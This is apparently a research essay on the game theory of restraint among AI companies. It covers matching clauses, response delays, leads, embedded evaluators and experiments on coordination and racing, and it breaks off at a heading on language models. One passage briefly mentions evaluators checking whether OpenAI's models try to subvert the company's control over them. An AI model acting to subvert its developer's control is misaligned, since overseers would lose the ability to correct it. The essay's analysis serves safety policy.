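Public evidence could influence companies more than the same evidence given to each one privately. Anthropic's training delay was public, so every rival knows that every other rival has seen it. The same is true of its decision in February to give up its promise to pause. Anyone hoping to encourage joint restraint would therefore want good news about compliance to be public, and would have reason to worry that a leaked safety lapse might weaken restraint even among companies that already knew about it.

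Companies might also try to pool what they know about the danger. In Morris and Shin's example, this works if a player who means to race gains nothing from the other's restraint. Both players can then truthfully report what they have seen, and they hold back whenever that is better for both. If a racing player gains from the other's restraint, no equilibrium has both players telling the truth and achieving this outcome, because a player who meant to race would exaggerate the danger. Unlike an independent evaluator, an AI company gains customers when a rival holds back, so its rivals have a reason to distrust its warnings.

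### How much trust two AI firms need

Nobody appears to have published a global-game analysis of the AI race. The last part of *Racing to Ruin* comes closest. There, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that are unsure whether their rivals are rational. Each firm may instead be a type that never stops. A rational firm would rather stop if its rival does too, but it learns only after a delay that the rival has stopped.

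The outcome depends on trust, meaning the chance that the rival is rational. When trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When it is moderate, they may both stop immediately or both race forever. When it is high, stopping immediately is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium.

The levels are surprisingly low with the paper's illustrative numbers. If news of a stop takes, on average, twice as long to arrive as a race lasts before disaster, the boundaries are at about a 9 per cent and a 17 per cent chance that the rival is rational. If that chance is 50 per cent, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4 per cent. But joint stopping in this example is worth more than eight times as much as endless racing, because firms that stop are safe from then on and keep their profits. In the matching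 game, joint restraint is worth only three times as much as joint racing, and a firm that holds back is exposed to whatever its rival does next.

Faster news about rivals doesn't always make it easier for firms to stop together. With about an 8 per cent chance that a rival is rational, the firms can agree to stop together if news is slow. If the average delay falls below 2.3 units, this is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather wait to see whether the other has stopped. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay is below about 0.6, which is short enough for a firm to risk stopping first. A clause that requires a company to hold back only after it has strong evidence about its rivals encourages this kind of waiting, and if every company adopts one, there may be no restraint for any of them to observe.

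### What players do in experiments

The experiments showed that non-binding promises can help people reach the better equilibrium. Other experiments have tested the factors at issue here, which are the number of players, private information and repetition.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people choose a number from 1 to 7. Each person earned more the higher the group's lowest number was, and less the higher their own number was. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. In the first round, 31 per cent of people chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 per cent were choosing 1. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on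 7.

The critical belief explains much of the difference. To choose 7 over 1, a player must see at least a 50 per cent chance that nobody else will choose 1. In a pair, that means being 50 per cent sure of one person, but in a group of 15 it means being about 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14, if they decide independently. An AI company with five important rivals is somewhere between the two, though any one of them can let it down, as in the large groups.

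*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) had groups of 15 choose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid off only if enough others chose it too. In some groups everyone knew exactly how much the risky choice could pay, and in others each person had a slightly inaccurate private figure. As the theory predicts, more than 90 per cent of participants behaved as if they took the risk whenever the possible payoff was above a cutoff. But they took it more often than risk dominance would suggest, and even more often when everyone knew the exact payoff. Their cutoffs generally fell between the one that global games theory predicts and the one that would have been best for the group.

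*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports a third experiment, the closest to a matching clause, in which people played dozens of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a fixed chance of another round. As in Skyrms's repeated game, w is one minus that chance, so the formula at the start of this section gives the critical belief for each version.

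| Chance of another round | Reward for joint cooperation | w | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.5 | Cooperation is not an equilibrium |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The other payoffs were 50 for defecting alone, 25 for joint defection and 12 for cooperating alone. Cooperation was an equilibrium in the versions with critical beliefs of 0.72 and 0.81, but it became rare as people gained experience. It became common at 0.27 and 0.16. At 0.38, where cooperation was risk-dominant, it still didn't take hold reliably. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation needs stricter conditions than being an equilibrium or even being risk-dominant.

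If AI companies behaved similarly, a clause would help little when w was between 0.4 and 0.5, and might be unreliable somewhat below 0.4. It would be much more likely to work at w = 0.25, at least between two companies. But these players had dozens of games in which to learn that trusting others left them worse off. A company may get only one or two chances to try joint restraint, and people's first choices tend to be more trusting than their later ones.

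Harsanyi and Selten's preference for payoff dominance therefore deserves more weight than it gets in the theory of global games. The fixed pairs who settled on 7 reached the equilibrium that was better for both players, even though they couldn't talk. Morris and Shin treat their pessimistic result as a benchmark, and expect that repeated play and institutions will often let people do better. Two leading companies might also reach the better equilibrium if they watch each other closely and have both said publicly that they would prefer to slow down. Six companies that each have to rely on all the others are much more like the large groups, in which most people ended up choosing 1.

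## How quickly a rival can respond, and what a head start is worth

A company that is sure its rivals will match may still drop its safeguards if they would respond too slowly. With the payoffs used so far, the limit on their delay is half the relevant period, or six months if the period is a year. A rival has to notice that the company has dropped its safeguards, confirm it, decide what to do and then act, and the company races alone until the rival has done all four.

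### From lapse to response

How soon other developers notice that a company has dropped a safeguard depends on the safeguard. Anyone can test the filter on a public chatbot, so they might notice its removal within days. Outsiders can't see the security around an unreleased model. Even if they could, OpenAI's April 2025 clause takes effect only once a rival has released its model. If a rival dropped its safeguards while training a model and using it internally, the clause would not let OpenAI respond during that time.

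After the rival's release, OpenAI has to confirm and assess the risk before it adjusts its safeguards. It has to find out what the rival's model can do, what safeguards that model has, and how much danger weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add. These checks make OpenAI less likely to lower its safeguards by mistake, but they also lengthen the rival's head start. A company that responded to the first rumour would deter rivals more effectively, but it would sooner or later start a race over a lapse that never happened.

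How quickly a company can respond to a rival depends on which safety measure it is dropping. It can switch off a filter in an afternoon, but if it has held back a training run for four months, starting the run still leaves it four months behind where it would have been.

The durations below are invented, but none of them is unreasonable for a large company.

| Step | Quick response | Response under OpenAI's conditions |
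|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 month | 3 months (until release) |
| Confirm | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Decide | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Act | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Unanswered share over a year (w) | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Payoff from dropping safeguards | 2 | 3.17 |

Restraint has a payoff of 3, so the quick response deters defection but the careful one does not. OpenAI could do some of this work in advance, for instance by routinely testing rivals' models and deciding how it would respond. Anthropic's procedure has a similar weakness, since its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust may have to approve the Risk Report first.

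### What a decisive lead does to the limit

The six-month limit is based on a payoff of 5 for racing alone (T). If racing alone could instead win a company lasting control of the most advanced AI, and this raised T to 21, the limit on w, which is (R − P)/(T − P), would fall from 2/4 to 2/20. Rivals would then have to respond within a tenth of the period, or about five weeks if the period is a year.

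This matters even if a company isn't convinced that a lead would be decisive. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that T is 21 and otherwise expects 5, the average is 6.6 and the limit is 4.3 months. At a 25 per cent chance, the average is 9 and the limit is three months.

This arithmetic assumes that the benefit of racing alone ends when the rival responds, but a company that started first may stay ahead. If being ahead in a joint race is worth 2 instead of 1, dropping safeguards yields 5w + 2(1 − w), and the limit on w is one third. If it is worth 3, as much as joint restraint, no response is fast enough. A long enough head start could also decide the race. If four months were enough, a rival that took five months to respond would be too late.

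### When progress stays hidden

In one version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate the longest response delay that mutual restraint can survive when leads last. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed at which firms pace, out of a maximum of 1. Firms discount future profits at the rate r.

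In this version, every model stays inside the company for a fixed time L before release. Until then it earns nothing and endangers nobody, and the rival cannot see it. Suppose both firms have been pacing and one starts to race. Its rival learns of this only after a time L, when the first of the faster models is released. The rival then races too, but its faster models take another L to come out. During that second period, the first firm's public models improve at speed 1 and the rival's at speed g, which gives the first firm a lead of L(1 − g). From then on both advance at full speed, so the lead never shrinks.

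Let B(L) be the value of cheating in this way, counted from the day the first faster model comes out and measured against the firm's profit on that day. If the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant λ,

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

The first part covers the time when the rival's public models are still pacing. The second covers the joint race that follows, multiplied by a factor for what the lasting lead adds to profits. Pacing forever is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)]. Joint pacing is an equilibrium as long as B(L) is no greater than this value, and L* is the longest lag for which that holds.

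With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, pacing is worth 0.4. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives, for hazards from 0.5 up to but not including 1,

L* = ln[1.25 / ((2 + λ)(1 − λ))] / (1.5 + λ).

| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag (L*) | Lead after that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Any | – |

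The limits of 0.5 and 1 are the cutoffs of the basic model. Below 0.5, better monitoring would achieve nothing, and at 1 or above, firms can pace without threatening each other. Between these values, restraint depends on the threat of a race, and the more dangerous the race would be, the longer a rival can take to respond without restraint breaking down.

The unit of time is arbitrary, so the lag of 0.20 is more useful when expressed as a share of the average time a race would last before disaster. The longest tolerable lag is about 14 per cent of that time at a hazard of 0.7 and 55 per cent at 0.9. Nobody has estimated these quantities for AI companies, and a modest error in the hazard would greatly change how long a lag is tolerable.

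In this version, joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of danger, because a firm that is tied with a racing rival can't slow the frontier alone.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A company racing in secret would then face the danger sooner, which is a reason not to race. But it can also use a hidden model to help build the next one, which would make its lead larger than L(1 − g).

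### When news of restraint travels slowly

Companies that want to stop also need their rivals to find out that they have stopped. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models this situation, assuming that stopping is permanent and that the rival learns of it after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind as its rival's technology improves, and it remains exposed to a disaster the rival may cause.

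If the average delay is long enough, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium even though each firm knows that the other is rational, but there are still equilibria in which both stop. With the paper's illustrative numbers, racing for ever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 times as long as a race would last before disaster. At exactly 15 times, news that one firm has stopped has only about a 6 per cent chance of reaching the other before the disaster, yet stopping first is worth as much as racing on, because a joint stop is so much more valuable than an endless race.

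Faster news removes the endless race, but both firms may still carry on past the point where they should have stopped, because each would like the other to stop first. A firm that holds out gains only the progress it makes before it hears that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news is fast enough, the average overshoot is below a bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

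The two models seem to disagree about how much delay companies can tolerate because they consider delays in learning different things. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival has to learn that a company is showing restraint, and would be glad to join in. In the model with hidden progress, it has to learn that a company is cheating, and the cheater benefits from every day of delay. Matching clauses are closer to the second case, because real companies can start again after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so might support an earlier stop, but might also sustain races that go on too long.

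### How far apart the companies are

The leading companies are close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the usual reading of such scores, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. They would prefer DeepSeek's model, with 1,424 points, to Anthropic's about 39 per cent of the time.

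The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the October gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests that anyone can download, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test.

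All of these figures describe publicly available models. A company's best internal model may be well ahead of them, and there is little public evidence of how far. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it launched the model. If a rival today dropped its safeguards seven months before a release, it would already have passed the six-month limit when OpenAI's clause first applied. Companies may well release models faster now.

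The finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July 2026 became public only on 5 November, almost four months later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A rival waiting for that judgement would have taken 31 per cent of a year to notice and confirm the milestone before deciding anything, even though METR had far better access than any rival.

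### What faster progress does to a fixed delay

METR also estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times that rate or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the underlying benchmark figure is 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI itself.

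Lawyers and boards may not work any faster than before. Suppose that what matters in a race is an amount of progress that used to take a year. At 1.9 times the old rate, it takes 6.3 months, and a three-month response leaves 48 per cent of it unanswered instead of 25. Joint restraint is still barely an equilibrium, but a company would have to be 83 per cent sure that its rival would match, up from 20 per cent. At the top of METR's interval, the unanswered share is 70 per cent and matching fails altogether. At the bottom, the share is 37.5 per cent, and restraint is still the better choice if the rival is as likely to match as not.

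Epoch AI's figures also suggest that progress may have sped up recently. The best models' scores on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would equal a lag of nearly seven months, but the open models were only four months behind. The comparison is rough because these are averages over few models.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster racing shortens the time available and also increases the lead a firm can gain before its rival responds. If top speed doubled while safety research kept its old pace, a firm racing alone would gain 1.5 units on its rival in each unit of time instead of 0.5, tripling the lead from any given response lag. With the same values for the other quantities, the hazard above which firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. At a hazard of 0.9, firms that could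 previously sustain pacing even with a fairly long lag could no longer sustain it at all. However, the hazard might also rise with speed, and AI might speed up safety research as well.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside an AI company with much the same access as employees. It could see a dangerous model months before release, which would shorten the time a rival needs to notice a lapse. If the same evaluator worked at both companies and judged their safeguards on one scale, it could also shorten the time the rival needs to confirm it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude from their model that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress in this way, because doing so reduces L.

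In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 researchers and others welcomed this in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions include that evaluators have full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are publicly known to have started.

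Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. For METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company and held some fifteen interviews.

In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are good choices but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with access limited to an agreed scope. Apollo may tell the public what those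 limits are.

Apollo's team will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. That matters for safety, but a rival deciding whether to match most needs to know whether OpenAI is still keeping its safeguards and how fast it is moving. An evaluator could help with that only if its agreement covered those questions and allowed it to publish the answers.

It would also have to publish quickly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating urgent concerns. If a company dropped a safeguard the day after a quarterly report, a rival that relied on the reports might not find out for three months. That delay would leave three months for everything else if T is 5 and no time if T is 9. If T is 21, the report would come far too late. The procedure for urgent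 concerns may therefore matter more to a matching clause than the reports do, and its warnings would have to reach rivals, or a government that could warn them.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The companies that most need to know whether Anthropic is racing could also make the best use of those details. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and a conclusion without the evidence might be enough for a matching clause. A rival doesn't need to know how Anthropic trains its models if an evaluator it trusts can confirm that the safeguards are in place.

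Evaluators cannot force a company to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may not achieve much if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to have embedded evaluators. This would matter for matching because a company that planned to cheat would have good reason to refuse evaluators, or to let a voluntary arrangement lapse before cheating.

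### Whether a lead would last

The best argument that a lead could become decisive is that AI now speeds up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to how much more productive researchers' labour has become. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling its overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. On a simple model in which these two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which brings Cotra's guess for today to about ten times.

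If better models keep making researchers more productive, a company three months ahead has better tools, so its lead grows. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

So far, though, rivals have kept up. In March, four companies were almost level, and developers of open models were months, not years, behind the leaders. Cotra's own account says leaders are slowed by having to find each new improvement themselves, while followers can learn from what leaders release. METR's work doesn't show Anthropic pulling away either. Its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included every developer's models, but METR attributes the difference to possible flaws in the measurements: Anthropic's earlier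 scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Rivals' record of catching up is good evidence that a lead of a few months has not been decisive so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next such lead. Most of that record comes from a time when AI did much less of the research. All of it comes from released models, and a company that wanted to turn a lead into lasting control might keep its best model to itself, which would give rivals less to learn from.

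A company that took both sides seriously might put the chance of a decisive lead at one in four. Rivals would then have to respond within a quarter of the relevant period. If that period has shrunk from a year to 6.3 months, they have less than seven weeks, about half as long as the quick response in the first table takes.

Companies could also make a head start less valuable. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The waiting period would also give rivals and regulators time to notice a new model before its owner could use it to extend a lead. But a company willing to drop its other safeguards in secret would presumably ignore the waiting period too, unless someone inside the company was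 checking.

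## How the clause works on a company that is ahead and on one that is behind

The examples so far gave both companies the same payoffs, but a leader and a laggard are unlikely to value a truce equally. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to the leader, which stays ahead while the truce lasts, and 2 to the laggard, which stays behind. The other payoffs stay the same for both companies: 5 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone.

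The limit on the unanswered share, (R − P)/(T − P), is then 3/4 for the leader and 1/4 for the laggard. Over a year, the leader would keep its safeguards even if the laggard took nine months to respond to a lapse, but the laggard would keep its own only if the leader responded within three. Joint restraint is still worth 3 on average, and if the companies shared that value equally, each could take six months to respond. Because the split is unequal, the company that gains less from restraint sets the limit, however much the other gains.

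The laggard also needs to be more confident that its rival will match. When each company takes about ten weeks to respond (w = 0.2), the leader should match if it sees at least an 8 per cent chance that the laggard will, but the laggard should match only if it sees at least a 50 per cent chance that the leader will.

The leader could make restraint worth more to the laggard, for instance by sharing safety techniques that the laggard would otherwise have to develop itself. If this moved half a point from the leader to the laggard, the limit would rise from three months to four and a half.

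The leader becomes the reluctant one if restraint lets the laggard catch up. Joint restraint might then be worth 2 to the leader and 4 to the laggard, and the limits would swap. Which case applies depends on the kind of restraint the companies agree to. If everyone slows down by the same proportion, the order stays the same. A ceiling on AI's abilities, like the one Altman and Brockman proposed in November, stops the leader first and lets the others continue until they reach it.

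A leader may also be reluctant to hold back because it expects to win the race. If joint racing were worth 3.8 to it instead of 1, its limit would fall to 1/6, below the laggard's. If joint racing were worth 4 or more, no response would be fast enough to make it hold back.

### When a leader should wait

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh analyze what a leader should do when its rival is behind but still advancing. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower always races. The leader advances until the frontier is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then stops until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Once both have caught up, the two firms advance together at the rate the threshold rises.

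The leader slows down at once if the distance it chooses is zero, and never slows down if the distance is infinite. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, one of these two choices is always best. If the hazard rises with distance, going a short distance and then pausing can be better than either. In one of the paper's examples, a leader already above the threshold does best to go a little further before stopping.

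The size of the lead matters because the leader gives it up by waiting. This example uses the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2), a constant hazard above the threshold, and a leader exactly at the threshold. A lead of 1 is the progress a firm makes at full speed in one unit of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the leader slows down only if its lead is below 0.04. At 0.9, it slows down with a lead of up to 0.29, and above 1 it slows down with a lead of any size.

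Safety must also be close behind the frontier. At a hazard of 0.9, even two companies that are level will wait for safety only if the frontier is no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. Beyond that, they would be exposed to danger for so long, and give up so much growth, that they do better to keep racing. A truce that would have worked early can therefore fail if the companies try it later.

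In this equilibrium, the follower can race without breaching the arrangement. Catching up quickly shortens the leader's wait, and if the follower were slow, the leader would have less reason to wait at all. In the model, a follower behind the frontier adds no danger. If a matching clause required the leader to race whenever the follower did, the leader would mistake this catching up for a breach and destroy the arrangement. For a matching clause to work between unequal companies, it has to define restraint as staying close to the safety threshold, at whatever speed that allows.

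The follower also gains more from the truce than the leader does. The table uses the earlier example of a leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Payoffs are per unit of each firm's own initial profit.

| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race throughout | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| The leader waits, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| The leader waits, then both keep pace with safety | 0.370 | 0.469 |

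In this model, a lasting truce raises the leader's payoff by 7 per cent and the follower's by 36 per cent, so the leader is the one that needs persuading.

### What Anthropic's promise offers a laggard

Anthropic's scenario for being in the lead resembles the leader's rule in this model, but it ends differently. In the model, joint restraint begins when the rival arrives. Under Appendix A, the duty to delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so it lapses at about that point. Any further delay depends on the separate scenario in which all relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

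A laggard therefore gets time to catch up but no assurance about what happens next. In the table, even if both firms race after it draws level, its payoff is 24 per cent higher than in a race from the start. The leader in that case ends up slightly worse off than if it had never waited. To get the rest of the gain, the laggard and every other competitor at the frontier would have to convince Anthropic that they had contained the risk. This gives a laggard some reason to work, before it catches up, on showing that its models are safe.

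But the scenario gives a laggard no reason to be careful while it catches up. Anthropic's delay does not depend on how careful the laggard is, and a laggard that drops its safeguards to move faster ends the delay sooner. Dropping safeguards is harmless in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the frontier is dangerous, but it would be less harmless if the second-best AI model could also help someone build a weapon.

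The delay would also be short. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the gaps among the American companies are smaller. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If that is right, a leader could use its whole lead for safety work and still have most of that work left when its rivals caught up.

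### What companies know about the gap

Researchers have used an older line of models to study how a lead affects safety when companies choose once and cannot respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

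A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team prefers to stay behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

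s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is half as great, it can afford twice as much safety, and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

In this model, a company with a large lead can take precautions and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down lets the rival catch up, so a large lead is a reason to keep going. Which model better describes an AI company depends on whether it can take precautions without losing first place. Testing an AI system for two more weeks probably wouldn't erase a three-month lead, but waiting for alignment research to mature might.

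In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information about capabilities can also increase the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, because both choose full safety. The chance is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is barely ahead cuts its precautions accordingly, but without any information about capabilities it can't tell when cutting them would help.

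Even in their model, private information can be more dangerous than public information. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with no information, 67 per cent with public information and 78 per cent with private information.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early version of work they published in 2024, Emery, Park and Trager think the result depends on two extreme assumptions, one of which is that a team with even the slightest advantage always wins. They replace this with a race in which an advantage only improves a team's chances, and vary how "decisive" the race is. Public information is still more dangerous than private information when the race is highly decisive, but it is often safer at more moderate levels.

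In their model, two companies that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, but two that learn they are close may start a race to the bottom. As the race becomes less decisive, laggards win more often, which is dangerous because they take more risks. But companies also gain less by cutting corners, so all except close rivals invest more in safety. When capabilities are public, this increase in safety outweighs the danger from laggards winning more often.

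The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues let the overall risk depend on every company's precautions and find that, for plausible values, the risk rises as the losers' precautions matter more. Losers tend to be laggards, which cut more corners, and each company has an incentive to rely on the others' efforts. This is another reason to doubt that a truce that leaves the laggard free to race would be as safe as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

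The leading American companies are close together, so on these models, publishing exact comparisons of their progress could make matters worse. That seems to conflict with the case for embedded evaluators, who could reveal a company's hidden progress to its rivals. The conflict arises because companies in the older models choose their safety once, so nobody can detect a lapse and respond, which leaves out the main benefit of such information. In a race where companies can respond, they need to know whether a rival has broken its word, and an evaluator might be able to tell them that without ranking their AI models.

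### A race between people

The July 2026 paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe step of 1 or an unsafe step of 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or shared them if there was a tie.

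An unsafe choice also earned more points within the round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But at the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A player who lost the race kept the points from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

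After the first round, people chose the unsafe step 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. They were no safer at 90 per cent than at 60, although the experimenters had predicted they would be. The experimenters also measured people's general appetite for risk separately, and it did not predict what they did in the race.

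In the main analysis, the rival's conduct was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. For players in an average position, the odds of one were more than 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. This result held in every version of the analysis, but narrowly missed statistical significance in a separate one that the experimenters had planned in advance. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result was barely significant even in the main analysis, and was no longer significant when the experimenters left out what players had done in the first round. After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play, if anything.

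The experiment better supports the idea that people respond to racing by racing than the idea that players who are behind are especially reckless, so the paper's title puts the weaker result first. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the predictions had failed, and they are hard to separate because a player usually falls behind when the other player takes unsafe steps.

### Why "always safe" fails

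The same paper works out which strategies would be equilibria. Suppose first that each player must be either always safe or always unsafe. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two safe players get 59 points each. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player that is unsafe against a safe one expects 49, so two safe players have no reason to change. Two unsafe players expect 27 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5, so two unsafe players have no reason to change either. The private risk of a setback therefore makes the game a stag hunt.

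But the players can see each other's moves, so "always safe" is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against an opponent who is always safe, a player can take one unsafe step, be safe for the rest of the race, and still finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one unsafe choice in nine means only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player expects about 99 points instead of 59.

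A player can protect itself by starting safe and then copying the opponent's last move. The paper compares this mirroring strategy with always playing safe, always playing unsafe, and starting unsafe before copying. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, mirroring is the only one of the four that is an equilibrium when both players use it. A player that always plays unsafe against a mirroring opponent stays half a step ahead and wins, but it has a 90 per cent chance of losing everything and expects only about 12 points.

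Joint racing is also unstable at that level. Two players who are always unsafe expect about 7 points each. If one switches to mirroring, it falls half a step behind after the first round and never catches up. It loses the race but keeps about 17 points with no risk of a setback. At 60 per cent, the same switch would cut its payoff from 27 to 17, so both players keep racing.

This is some of the most direct support in the literature for making restraint conditional, because a rival can exploit an unconditional promise with a single step, and a conditional promise deters the rival from taking it. But the argument works at 90 per cent because the player in second place is safe from the disaster. A company that lost the AI race would not be safe from a disaster that struck everyone. People also didn't reach the equilibrium, and still chose the unsafe step more than half the time at the highest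 risk.

### Language models in the same race

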